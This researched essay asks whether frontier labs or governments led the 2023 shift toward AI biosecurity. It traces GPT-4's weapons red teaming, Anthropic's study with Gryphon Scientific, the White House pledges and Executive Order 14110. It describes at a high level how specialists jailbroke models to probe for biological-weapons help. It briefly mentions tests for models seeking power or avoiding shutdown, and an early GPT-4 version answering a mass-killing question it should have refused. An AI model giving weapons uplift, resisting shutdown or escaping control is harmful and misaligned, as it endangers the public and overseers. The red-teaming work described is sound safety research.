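# Whether AI labs or governments led the turn to AI biosecurity in 2023

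## What changed in 2023 and what it would mean to have led it

AI biosecurity is the effort to stop people from using artificial intelligence to cause harm with pathogens or toxins. At the start of 2023 it was mostly a subject for specialists. By the end of the year, the leading AI companies and leaders of the US and British governments were naming such misuse among the gravest dangers of AI. Three groups could have brought about this change. The first is the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The second is the governments that began to make policy for these labs, and the third is the outside experts and funders who advised both labs and governments.

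### The basic ideas

In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) distinguish biosecurity, which concerns deliberate misuse, from biosafety, which concerns accidents in legitimate research. Governments usually group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones under the label CBRN. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for singling out biology. The first is that a virus, unlike the other weapons, can spread far beyond the people it first reaches. The second is that DNA synthesis has become cheaper and laboratory kits more standard, so a shortage of materials is less of an obstacle to attackers, and a lack of know-how accounts for more of what still holds them back.

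Two kinds of AI model bear on that know-how. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text and can explain, plan and troubleshoot. A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as protein sequences, and proposes new molecules. Sandbrink (2023) introduced the term "biological design tool" in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, and argued that chatbots could give more people access to existing knowledge, while design tools could let already skilled groups make something worse than nature has produced. Sandbrink's example for chatbots is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose attempts at biological weapons failed even though a trained virologist led them, perhaps in part because the virologist misunderstood a basic fact that a chatbot could have explained. The nearest demonstration for design tools involved chemicals.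 In March 2022 researchers reported that they had reversed the goal of a drug-discovery model so that it favoured toxicity. Within hours, according to Chan and colleagues, the model had produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, none of which the researchers made.

How worried anyone should be depends on uplift, or how much a model adds to what a person could do with other tools, such as a search engine. In 2023 nobody had a good measurement of it. In the best-known demonstration, students without scientific training in an MIT class questioned chatbots for an hour (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*). The chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and ways to obtain them. But no comparison group tried the task with the internet alone, as Sandbrink pointed out, so the exercise showed what chatbots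 would tell people without measuring uplift.

Controlled studies came later, and their results depend on the task. Chan and colleagues cite one in which novices with a language model were about four times as accurate on computer-based biosecurity tasks as novices with only the internet. In another, with 153 participants, novices with access to language models were not significantly more successful at laboratory tasks. Companies and officials in 2023 had neither result and were acting on a forecast, so it matters more whose judgement they relied on.

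They checked mainly through red teaming, in which people, often outside specialists, try to make a model behave harmfully so that its developer can fix the problem.

### From one risk among twelve to a named priority

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, along with the *GPT-4 System Card*, which reports the model's risks, tests and safeguards. The card lists twelve risks. Biology has no entry of its own, and biological weapons appear with nuclear, radiological and chemical ones in the entry on the spread of weapons.

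Four months later, in July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection) made voluntary safety pledges at the White House. They promised that their red teams would give significant attention to five subjects, with "bio, chemical, and radiological risks" listed first (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research institute GovAI, Ee and O'Brien read the pledges as making cybersecurity and biosecurity the priority areas for safety. Eight more companies made pledges in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

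On 30 October President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), one part of which deals with AI and CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". By then, politicians had taken up the subject in public. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes British prime minister Rishi Sunak and US vice president Kamala Harris on the danger. In mid-November the news site Semafor ran an article headlined *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*.

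President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The companies still kept biological risk as a priority. Anthropic reported that, by September 2025, every safety framework a frontier lab had released made some reference to it.

### When work began and when the public heard of it

Many of these efforts began in private months before they were made public. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, but the weapons tests became public only in March 2023, through the system card and coverage such as Gaulkin's 2023 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about the weapons experts who tested the model. Anthropic described its own biosecurity study in late July 2023, first in the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), which its chief executive gave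 to a Senate subcommittee, and a day later in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). The company said the work had taken six months, so it must have begun around January. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, said the consultancy began working with AI developers, including Anthropic, in February.

Jason Matheny heads RAND, a research organisation that runs several research centres for the US government. On 8 March 2023, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, he told senators that AI might help to design pathogens much more destructive than natural ones (Matheny, 2023). Both labs had started work privately before then, but neither had reported publicly, so Matheny was first only if private work doesn't count, and he preceded OpenAI's public report by no more than days. Credit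 for the July pledges is also hard to assign, because companies and officials talked before they announced anything, and the announcement date doesn't show who first brought up biology.

In the list that follows, "private" marks the start of work that became known later, and "public" marks a publication, speech, meeting or signature.

- March 2022 (public): Researchers report that a drug-discovery model can propose toxic molecules.
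- August 2022 (private): OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 and begins recruiting outside experts to test it.
- About January 2023 (private): Anthropic begins its study of biological misuse.
- February 2023 (private): Gryphon Scientific begins working with AI developers, by Casagrande's account.
- 8 March 2023 (public): Matheny warns a Senate committee about AI and the design of pathogens.
- Mid-March 2023 (public): OpenAI publishes the GPT-4 system card.
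- May 2023 (public): Harris meets the heads of leading AI labs, as Ee and O'Brien note.
- June 2023 (public): Soice and colleagues describe the MIT classroom exercise.
- June 2023 (public): Sandbrink distinguishes the risks of chatbots from those of biological design tools.
- 21 July 2023 (public): The White House announces the pledges of seven companies.
- 25 July 2023 (public): Amodei tells senators that AI could make large biological attacks easier within two to three years.
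- 26 July 2023 (public): Anthropic publishes an outline of its biology study.
- 26 July 2023 (public): Four companies launch the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, as Ee and O'Brien report.
- 12 September 2023 (public): The White House announces pledges from eight more companies.
- 25 September 2023 (public): The Telegraph reports Sunak's fears about AI and bioweapons, which CNAS cites.
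- 30 October 2023 (public): Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 1 November 2023 (public): Harris speaks in London of AI-formulated bioweapons, as CNAS records.
- 15 November 2023 (public): Semafor calls AI-assisted bioterrorism the top concern of OpenAI and Anthropic.
- 6 December 2023 (public): Casagrande describes Gryphon's tests to a Senate forum.

### Four meanings of "led"

To say that labs or governments led this change can mean that they raised the concern first, acted on it first, caused the other side to act, or decided what the priority would include. One side could have led in some of these senses but not others, and each sense needs its own kind of evidence.

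The evidence for who first raised the concern is the earliest dated statement linking AI specifically to biological weapons. General alarm about AI or engineered pandemics does not count. This is the easiest of the four to check, but the answer may not be clear-cut. The toxic-molecule experiment was published before any lab or government statement on the list. It concerned chemical agents, though the researchers said the method would extend to larger biological molecules. It was also not wholly independent of governments, because the researchers did the work after a conference series set up by the Swiss government invited them to speak on misuse.

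Acting first means being the first to run tests, sign contracts, hire staff, set budgets or instruct agencies, each of which has a starting date. Work that began in private counts in full, which probably favours the companies, because a lab gains credit by telling people how early it began, while an agency may have reasons to keep early work on weapons secret. Some work that began in private is therefore probably still unknown.

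Dates alone cannot show that one side caused the other to act. The best proof would be a record of officials changing their plans after learning of a lab's findings, or of a lab changing its plans after hearing from officials. Amodei told senators that Anthropic had recently briefed a number of government officials, who found the results disquieting. He also noted that Matheny had raised similar concerns in March. These remarks show that lab executives were briefing officials and listening to people close to government, but not that anyone changed a plan as a result.

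Deciding what a policy contains is a separate achievement from any of these. A policy on biological misuse can cover chatbots, design tools or both. It can target amateurs or states, and it can rely on tests of models or on synthesis screening, the checks that sellers of made-to-order DNA run on orders and customers. Evidence of who decided the content comes from comparing what the labs tested with what officials later wrote, and from any drafts that show who added each item. A government could take the concern from a lab and still lead in this sense by redefining it. If officials only gave the labs' priority wider reach or more force, they are better described as amplifying it.

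### Why coming first does not prove influence

Even if the labs started before governments, officials might have reached the same view without them, because both drew on the same people and the same recent history. Covid-19 had just shown what a pandemic could do. Casagrande's firm red-teamed models for Anthropic and worked with RAND on an experiment in which teams planned attacks on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. If a company and a government hear from the same adviser a few months apart, the second to act will seem to have followed the first. OpenAI conceded a similar point about its own tests, writing that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks already "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

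Similar wording doesn't necessarily mean that officials borrowed from OpenAI. Biden's order defines red teaming as a structured effort "to find flaws and vulnerabilities", which is very close to the definition in the GPT-4 system card of seven months earlier. But OpenAI had taken its wording from an earlier publication, which officials could have read too.

A jump in the models' abilities might also have prompted both labs and governments to act at the same time. Casagrande's team compared the model it was studying with versions meant to simulate models from several months or a year earlier, and those versions were significantly worse at answering questions about biological weapons. Casagrande wrote that if the team had done its study a year sooner, it would probably have judged the risk to be low. An improvement of that size would worry anyone who tested the models, and the labs would worry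 first because they have access first. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before the public did. We should therefore expect the labs to have had some head start even if they had no influence on officials.

Influence should leave more specific evidence, such as an official text repeating a detail found only in one lab's work, or a policy changing soon after a briefing. If agencies that had no contact with the labs adopted the same priority at about the same time, a shared source or a jump in capability is the better explanation.

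### The three positions

Those who credit the labs argue that companies commissioned tests for biological misuse before officials asked for them, then took the results to Washington. On this view, the government adopted a priority the companies already had.

The case for governments is that people with national-security experience warned of the danger before the labs spoke publicly, and that officials turned companies' separate efforts into common pledges and then into federal policy. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), a July Associated Press report carried by PBS, fits this account because it describes the safeguards as "brokered by" the Biden administration.

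The remaining view is that a fairly small community of biosecurity specialists, research institutes and philanthropic funders was concerned before either labs or governments were, and supplied both with the arguments, the people and many of the tests.

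## The case for the labs: OpenAI tested GPT-4 for weapons help in 2022

The earliest dated evidence that the labs led comes from OpenAI, which began recruiting outside testers for GPT-4 in August 2022, about five months before Anthropic's biosecurity study began and seven months before Matheny's warning to the Senate. Most public information about the tests comes from two documents that OpenAI released with the model, the system card and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The rest comes from testers who later spoke to journalists or wrote about the work.

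### The testers

More than 50 people took part in the testing. OpenAI approached researchers and industry professionals, mainly from thirteen fields, including chemistry, biorisk, nuclear risks, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare. In its technical report, OpenAI gives only four fields as examples, one of which is biorisk. The testers tried an early version of the model with few safeguards and later versions with more. OpenAI then used their findings to train the model further, for example to refuse requests for help with dangerous chemicals.

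*OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a Financial Times article, draws on interviews with more than a dozen of these testers. Each had spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, and OpenAI had paid most of them about $100 an hour. If that held for all 50 or so, the company bought 500 to 2,000 hours of testing for at most about $200,000, and only part of that testing concerned weapons. This is a small sum for a company in which Microsoft had just agreed to invest around $10 billion (Albergotti, 2023, *ChatGPT creator Sam Altman visits Washington to meet lawmakers*). The estimate leaves out staff time and the cost of holding back a finished model for more than half a year.

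Among the testers, Andrew White, a chemical engineer, has the best-documented weapons-related work. He had used early versions of GPT-4 since September 2022, according to the University of Rochester's *Large language models could be the catalyst for a new era of chemistry* (2023). So at least one person qualified to test for chemical weapons had access within weeks of when OpenAI began recruiting testers.

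There is less evidence of biological testing. The Financial Times named fourteen testers and described none as a specialist in biology or biosecurity. Gaulkin (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, repeated the system card's statement that specialists in biological risks had taken part, but the testers the article describes worked on military uses of AI, chemical weapons or the verification of nuclear warheads. The remaining source is OpenAI's own account, which gives no separate date for the biological tests. They probably began in 2022, since OpenAI was recruiting from August, but they could have run into early 2023.

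### How the weapons tests worked

OpenAI divided its weapons testing into four domains: nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical. In each, testers checked whether the model could supply information needed to develop, acquire or spread such a weapon. They combined red teaming with stress testing and boundary testing, which look for failures in unusual cases.

In one part of the work, testers put a set of questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and found that the research took less time with GPT-4. OpenAI reported that in some cases the model saved several hours with no loss of accuracy. The company concluded that the main danger lay in the model's ability to find information that was public but hard to locate, and to put it in terms a non-expert could follow. The people most likely to benefit were individuals and small groups without scientific training.

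This comparison was an early attempt to measure uplift, and unlike the later MIT classroom exercise, it had a baseline of what people could find without a chatbot. But the comparison was rough, and OpenAI did not publish the number of questions or testers, the research times, or whether the same person researched a question both ways. Gaulkin wrote that there had been no rigorous comparison of speed. The testers were specialists, so the conclusion about untrained users extended what experts saw to people without their training. OpenAI did not publish a controlled experiment on biology until January 2024.

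The tests also found many weaknesses in the model. Many answers were too vague to use or proposed impractical solutions, and some contained errors that would have delayed anyone who relied on them. Longer answers were more likely to be wrong. The model gave useful feedback on plans for acquiring what a weapon would require, but testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI judged that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to produce a weapon, because a builder would also need equipment and materials that are hard to buy. The testers did not estimate how likely anyone was to try to build one.

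White's account is more alarming. He told Murgia that he had used GPT-4, connected to outside sources of information, to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that testers could not get new substances from the model. The added tools may explain the difference, since OpenAI discusses such combinations in a separate part of the system card. Its published example there starts from a harmless cancer drug.

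Other specialists were less worried. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations who spent about ten hours testing the model for security risks, told Gaulkin, "I didn't think it was that scary." Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, commenting on the published card, noted that the model did not seem to supply the scientific steps that come after acquiring materials. Results like these gave OpenAI good reason to keep testing for weapons help, but did not force it to put biology ahead of its other concerns.

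### Why OpenAI tested for weapons

In the system card, OpenAI says it chose the fields because of risks already seen in language models and other AI systems, and because users were increasingly interested in applying language models in certain domains. The company first tested the areas it guessed were most dangerous, then adjusted as it went. It mentions no government request, either in explaining these choices or in discussing the biases in its recruiting.

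Paul Röttger, who works on detecting toxic content and joined the red team in autumn 2022, told Smith (2023), in *'The risk surface is massive'*, that private companies were deciding what their models may produce with little oversight from outside auditors or governments. His remark is consistent with the case for the labs, but he had tested hateful and violent content and was talking about material that is offensive but legal. Officials could have left those decisions to OpenAI and still have discussed weapons with the company.

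OpenAI's silence about governments is weaker evidence than it appears, because the company described its reasons as "including but not limited to" the two it gave. Those two reasons also suit weapons less well than the other fields, and OpenAI never explained specifically why it included weapons. For risks already observed, it cites a 2021 survey of harms from language models and a 2022 paper on models that write code. It cites no case of a chatbot helping someone with a weapon, and the weapons section refers to no scientific work on biology or chemistry, not even the toxic-molecule experiment of March 2022.

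OpenAI admitted that its recruiting probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind, and that most participants had ties to English-speaking Western countries. If weapons were included because of this recruiting bias, the concern was already circulating among the researchers and companies that OpenAI knew. This would support the claim that labs led governments, but not that they led outside experts, because OpenAI mentioned academics and AI firms together and did not say which had the idea first.

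An earlier OpenAI statement about biological misuse would considerably strengthen the labs' claim, but the system card cites none. The company's previous work on misuse that it cites covers disinformation, code-writing models and general lessons from running its products. OpenAI can therefore claim to have started testing early, but it has a weak claim to have raised the concern first, because its first documented public statement on it came a few days after Matheny's testimony and a year after the toxic-molecule paper.

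### One risk among twelve

The system card lists weapons fifth among twelve risks, but this is weak evidence of priority because OpenAI explained in a footnote that the categories overlapped and were not ranked. Better evidence is how much attention weapons received compared with other risks, and what OpenAI asked others to work on next.

The best evidence that OpenAI was ahead of the industry comes from John Burden, who studies the evaluation of AI systems at Cambridge. He told Gaulkin that he had seen policy papers treat such risks as a future threat, but could not recall another developer devoting whole paragraphs to what a real system could do.

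Work on weapons appears to have been one task among many at OpenAI, and the staff credits in the GPT-4 technical report don't suggest that it was the company's main worry. The report credits one person, Sarah Shoker, under the heading that covers non-proliferation, humanitarian law and national security. It credits four people under economic impact, and three each under privacy and overreliance (people trusting the model too much). These counts are a crude measure, since colleagues listed under general safety testing may also have helped with the weapons work.

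OpenAI singled out other risks for special concern. It called the risk that a race between developers would lower safety standards a concern "of particular importance". It was also particularly interested in testing for "power-seeking", meaning the possibility that a model would act to gain resources or avoid being shut down, "due to the high risks it could present". It gave a separate organisation, the Alignment Research Center, early access to run those tests. The weapons section contains no language as strong as this. The card's closing list of subjects on which OpenAI especially wanted more research includes economic effects, public participation in decisions about models, dangerous new behaviours, and ways to understand how models work, but not weapons.

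One tester's account raises doubts about how seriously OpenAI took the testing as a whole. Nathan Labenz, a software entrepreneur, got access to GPT-4 as a customer in August 2022, asked whether there was a safety review, and joined the red team. In his November 2023 essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he recalled about 30 participants, only half of them engaged, and very little direction from the company. When he asked whether the model had to meet any conditions before release, OpenAI would not tell him. A later version that was supposed to refuse dangerous requests still answered a question about how to kill as many people as possible.

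Labenz had reason to resent OpenAI, which removed him from the project after learning that he had discussed it with outsiders. But he supported the launch, and his essay praises much of what the company did afterwards, so his account is harder to dismiss as a grievance. His figure of 30 is also compatible with OpenAI's figure of more than 50, since he left before the tests ended and the company may have added people later. Many of the testers who spoke to Murgia, however, called the assessment rigorous. Both views could be right if OpenAI gave some specialists a clear task and left generalists like Labenz to find their own.

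In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*, one tester, the Harvard researcher Aviv Ovadya, talked mostly about damage to trust and public institutions, not about weapons.

OpenAI can fairly be said to have acted first, because it started testing for weapons risks while others were still talking in general terms, and it published the results where officials could read them. It did not need to think weapons the worst of its twelve risks to lead a change. But the March card can't explain why biology came first in a list of five subjects for red teaming by July 2023. In March, OpenAI had not ranked biology first, and even the technical report's example of expert testing was a chemical one.

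### Borrowed definitions and early contacts with officials

The only visible government influence on the weapons section is its vocabulary. OpenAI took its definition of proliferation from NATO and its definition of "dual use" (suited to both commercial and military purposes) from the US Department of Commerce. Gaulkin thought this might be the first Silicon Valley product launch to cite NATO's definition. The four domains are also the ones that governments group as CBRN. This grouping may be partly why biology did not stand out, since it placed biological weapons beside nuclear and radiological ones as equal parts of a single problem.

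Governments had defined the category long before any chatbot existed, but that alone doesn't make the tests partly a government achievement, because a company can use an official definition without a government asking it to run a test. The dates in OpenAI's references also suggest that the definitions were added late. Staff consulted the NATO page on 27 February 2023 and the Commerce page on 13 March, the day before the launch. They may only have been checking sources they had used from the start, but the dates fit better with writing up results than with planning an experiment.

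OpenAI was in contact with American politicians before March. In 2021 the company sent its chief scientist to show lawmakers its image generator, DALL-E, according to the New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). In January 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive, previewed GPT-4 at an off-the-record breakfast with members of Congress and told them it had better security features. Albergotti reported at the time that Altman's meetings that week covered what ChatGPT could and could not do and OpenAI's aim of building AI that thinks as well as a human. Neither article mentions biology or weapons.

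The testers had been at work for months by January, so these meetings cannot have been the reason OpenAI recruited them. OpenAI sought out the lawmakers, and nothing about the meetings suggests that lawmakers were setting it tasks. The meetings also don't show that Altman told Congress about the weapons tests. The evidence still doesn't cover defence and intelligence agencies, whose conversations with OpenAI would be much less likely to reach a newspaper.

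OpenAI thanks fourteen people in the system card's acknowledgements for comments on drafts, including Matheny, who warned senators on 8 March. OpenAI did not say which parts he read, or when. If he saw the weapons section before he testified, the lab's findings may have informed a warning that is now used as evidence that governments led. If his comments shaped that section, a national-security adviser had some influence on the lab. In either case, his testimony and the card, which came out within a week of each other, are not two fully independent discoveries of the same danger.

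## The case for the labs: Anthropic's biosecurity study and Senate testimony

Anthropic started testing for biological misuse later than OpenAI but focused on it more. It chose biology alone to try out a new kind of safety test, hired biosecurity specialists to help run it, changed its products in response and briefed officials on the results. This study is the most likely to have influenced the US government of all the private work that companies are known to have done before July 2023.

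### How the specialists tested the model

In earlier red teaming, Anthropic had used crowdworkers, who are recruited online for small paid tasks. They can recognise an abusive reply, but few would know whether a reply about virology is correct. For the biology study, Anthropic turned to Gryphon Scientific, whose staff had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. Casagrande, Gryphon's executive chair, wrote that Anthropic had approached the firm. Gryphon started in February, while Anthropic said the study began around January. The two dates are consistent if Anthropic spent a few weeks preparing.

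The specialists and Anthropic's staff first settled what would count as dangerous. Anthropic explained that an attacker often needs many accurate pieces of information in the right combination, so a single alarming reply proves little. The group had to decide which information mattered, how someone would combine it, and how often the model would need to be right.

The specialists then used the model through a secure interface without the monitoring that Anthropic applied to public users, and learned to "jailbreak" it, or get round its refusals. They spent more than 150 hours on this work, which is only about four working weeks for one person but was a lot by the standards of the time. If OpenAI's testers divided their estimated 500 to 2,000 hours evenly among thirteen fields, each field received about 40 to 150 hours, so Anthropic's specialists probably spent at least as long on biology as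 OpenAI's testers did.

Gryphon also wrote a rubric of several dozen questions about critical gaps in an attacker's knowledge, covering every stage from choosing a biological agent to carrying out an attack. The team asked each question at least ten times because a chatbot's answers to the same question can vary in quality.

### What they found, and how older models compared

According to Casagrande, the models answered almost all the questions correctly at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly every time. He thought they could help both experienced scientists working outside their training and people who knew much less. One member of the team had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory that studied a virus capable of causing a pandemic, and found that the models could help with common problems in such work at about a postdoctoral level.

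"At least sometimes" is a low standard, though. One correct answer in ten would meet it, and a person who needs to ask often can't tell which answer is right. Casagrande acknowledged that the models often made mistakes or invented answers. Anthropic was more reserved in its own summary, where it reported that its model gave expert-level answers infrequently in most of the areas studied and frequently in others.

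The evidence of change over time is more important. Working with the developers, Gryphon asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times and compared the current model with versions that simulated older models. The simulated older models did much worse, and Casagrande thought a study in 2024 might find models that could truly help an attacker.

Repeating a question many times is useful because a new ability may appear only rarely at first. If a model answers correctly with probability *p*, the chance of at least one correct answer in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that gets a hard question right once in 100 attempts has a less than 10% chance of answering it correctly in ten attempts, but would give about 100 correct answers in 10,000. Testers could then distinguish it from an older model that was right once in 1,000 attempts. With only ten attempts each, both models would probably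 score zero.

Amodei explained the study further in an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He was concerned about steps that are scattered across many textbooks, or that laboratory workers know only from practice, such as working out why a procedure has failed. The models could sometimes supply these steps, but mostly could not. When Patel likened the trend to going from one correct answer in 100 to one in ten, Amodei agreed. He was not worried about frightening replies that anyone could find with a search engine, and thought they distracted people from the real danger.

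That was an illustration rather than a published result. Anthropic and Gryphon did not release the success rates or explain how they simulated the older models. They had good reason to withhold the questions and answers, but overall percentages would probably have given little help to an attacker and would have let outsiders judge how steep the trend was.

### No comparison with a search engine

Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and could make some otherwise impossible tasks possible. It thought both effects were probably small but growing fairly fast. But it had not measured them, and it listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. OpenAI had gone further in measuring such effects with its rough test of GPT-4.

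Casagrande called the lack of large comparisons a major shortcoming of the work so far. Gryphon's experiment with RAND was a first attempt at one. Teams with a language model planned the operational side of an attack significantly better than teams with only the internet, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the scientific side. Few teams took part, so Casagrande treated the result as preliminary. In 2025 Anthropic said that a 2023 experiment with a similar design, probably this one, had found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans.

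### From a trend to a forecast

Anthropic warned that the danger could become real in two to three years. In his written testimony, Amodei called this a "straightforward extrapolation" from current systems. He estimated a model's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the training algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year.

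Multiplied together, these rates give growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years. Such growth supports the expectation that models would improve a great deal, but it doesn't show when they would master a particular step in biology. To estimate the timing, Amodei had to rely on the comparison with older models, which covered about a year. He told Patel that he was not certain of the forecast and that the odds "could be 50-50".

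Anthropic's later tests suggest that the forecast was about right. In March 2025, the company reported in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* that its models had expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology but were still below the threshold for substantially higher risk. Within months it could no longer rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with a basic scientific education develop biological weapons, and it released the model with stronger protections as a precaution. In controlled trials, participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with access to Claude 4 models scored much higher than those with only the internet. A 2024 laboratory trial with eight participants had found no benefit.

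In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei estimated that models had perhaps doubled or tripled the likelihood of success in several areas. He thought that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science degree, but not one in biology, through the whole process. This is close to what he had predicted, though the company was largely checking its own forecast. It weakens the suspicion that Anthropic made up the danger to attract attention, but it doesn't show who led in 2023.

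### Safeguards and requests to Congress

By the time Amodei testified, Anthropic had changed its public model. It adjusted the training so the model could better distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology, and added filters to make it harder to extract a chain of expert-level answers. It also built systems to detect and stop users who broke its rules. Amodei described these measures four days after the White House announced the July pledges, so work on them must have begun before the announcement. This is good evidence that the company acted without waiting for a formal commitment, although it may already have known what the pledges would contain.

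In his testimony, Amodei grouped the risks of AI by how soon they might arrive. Short-term risks, such as bias, breaches of privacy and misinformation, were already present or about to be. Medium-term risks were two to three years away and included people using models that had become much better at science, especially biology, to cause large-scale destruction. Long-term risks came from systems that could act on their own and escape human control, which at worst might threaten all of humanity. He focused mostly on the medium-term risks because they combined "imminence and severity".

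Amodei asked Congress to require tests of new models both during training and before release. He said risks to national security, including the misuse of biology, should have "top priority in testing", though the tests could also cover bias, misinformation and loss of control. Some companies, including his own, had already committed to this type of testing in pledges to the White House. He wanted a law to extend this testing to every developer of powerful models and block the release of any model that failed. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially.

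This request is stronger evidence that labs led than the warning is. Anthropic had tested for a risk, ranked it above others, and then asked the government to adopt that ranking in law. Amodei also said it would be natural for government and independent bodies to lead such tests, especially where they had specialist expertise. Anthropic was offering officials a priority and a method, and it expected them to take over much of the work.

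### How senators and reporters responded

The senators asked little about biology, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, mentioned the short timeline for biological dangers in his opening remarks, but his first question was about threats to the 2024 election. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, chip supplies from Taiwan and workers' pay in Kenya. Amy Klobuchar focused on elections and fraud, and Marsha Blackburn on privacy and musicians' livelihoods.

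Blumenthal returned to biology later, but he partly changed Anthropic's concern and did not adopt its order of priorities. Amodei had warned about people using a model as an assistant, while Blumenthal spoke of a superhuman AI that might develop a pandemic virus on its own, a long-term risk in Amodei's scheme. Blumenthal called for an agency to research countermeasures against both human misuse and harmful action by AI itself.

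One exchange shows more direct influence, with a detail of Anthropic's study shaping a senator's question about legislation. Blumenthal recalled Amodei telling him privately about the work with biosecurity experts, and contrasted it with another company that had apparently used graduate students for the same task. He asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that the standard of expertise should be high, but declined to criticise other companies and warned against fixed rules, since testers were still learning which methods worked. Blumenthal also used the example to argue that voluntary, unspecific pledges were not enough.

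Reporters gave biology much more prominence than the senators did. In a Reuters report, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, Bartz described both parties as focusing on that danger, but the Hawley remark she quoted was a general one about making AI good for Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) also led with weapons. Kasperowicz (2023) repeated the forecast for Fox News in *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns*.

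The forecast spread further in the autumn. Science Business repeated it in coverage before Britain's AI safety summit in November, and a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center quoted it alongside Biden's executive order and a call by Altman for regulation. The testimony therefore gave Anthropic's concern a wide public audience, even though it had not dominated the hearing.

Some coverage was sceptical. *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, in the Indianapolis Business Journal, noted the view that exaggerating AI's power could help companies sell it. In November Semafor argued there was not yet enough evidence that chatbots increased the risk of bioterrorism, especially compared with a search engine. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who had interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States and the Soviet Union, told Semafor that biological work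 depends on practical skills that AI can't replace. Casagrande replied that the models were far more capable in science than he had expected. Anthropic declined to say more about its findings.

These objections concern the size of the danger, so they do little to settle who made it a priority. But if the sceptics were right about the evidence in 2023, the facts alone did not require anyone to put biology first, so the choices of the people who promoted the subject matter more. Anthropic was prominent among them.

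### Whether Anthropic's study moved officials

The hearing took place after the July pledges, and after senators had introduced a bill on AI and biosecurity, so it cannot explain either. Any influence Anthropic had on those steps must have come from its private work, which is possible because the study had begun months earlier.

Amodei's best evidence of influence is that the company had briefed people who found the results "disquieting". In his written testimony, these people included US officials and staff of private research institutes, but in his spoken remarks he mentioned only the officials. He did not name any agency, and he said only that the meetings were recent. A briefing in May could have affected the pledges, but one in mid-July probably could not. The company that gave the briefings is also the source for how the listeners reacted.

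Anthropic made a stronger claim the day after the hearing, when it wrote that it had been pleased to "advocate for and join in" the White House commitments, and quoted their reference to biosecurity. If the company pushed for the commitments before officials had settled on them, it helped cause the government to act. But Anthropic did not say when it began advocating for them or whether it proposed the reference to biosecurity, so it may only have supported an official draft.

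Casagrande also briefed White House officials, Bloomberg Law reported in *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). The MIT Media Lab says Kevin Esvelt prepared a demonstration with ChatGPT, and this appears to be the one Casagrande brought, so the briefing is not evidence that the Anthropic study reached the officials.

In citing Matheny's testimony, Amodei acknowledged that Matheny had spoken publicly first, but not that he had prompted the study, which was already under way. Amodei may have cited him mainly to show that a respected national-security expert shared his view. Anthropic's post also credited other researchers, linking to OpenAI's system card and the MIT classroom exercise. Both appeared after the study had begun, so they can't explain why Anthropic started it.

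It is still unclear who first suggested biology to Anthropic. Casagrande's account rules out the possibility that Gryphon went to the company with a warning, but someone else may have given Anthropic the idea. Anthropic had decided to make biology a priority, but outside experts played a large part in defining the danger once the work began. Gryphon wrote the questions, and in a later project for Anthropic it brought together more than 20 biosecurity specialists to identify the kinds of misuse that the models should refuse to assist. They looked beyond weapons to other harms, including damage to ecosystems and disruption of laboratories.

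### Why Anthropic chose biology

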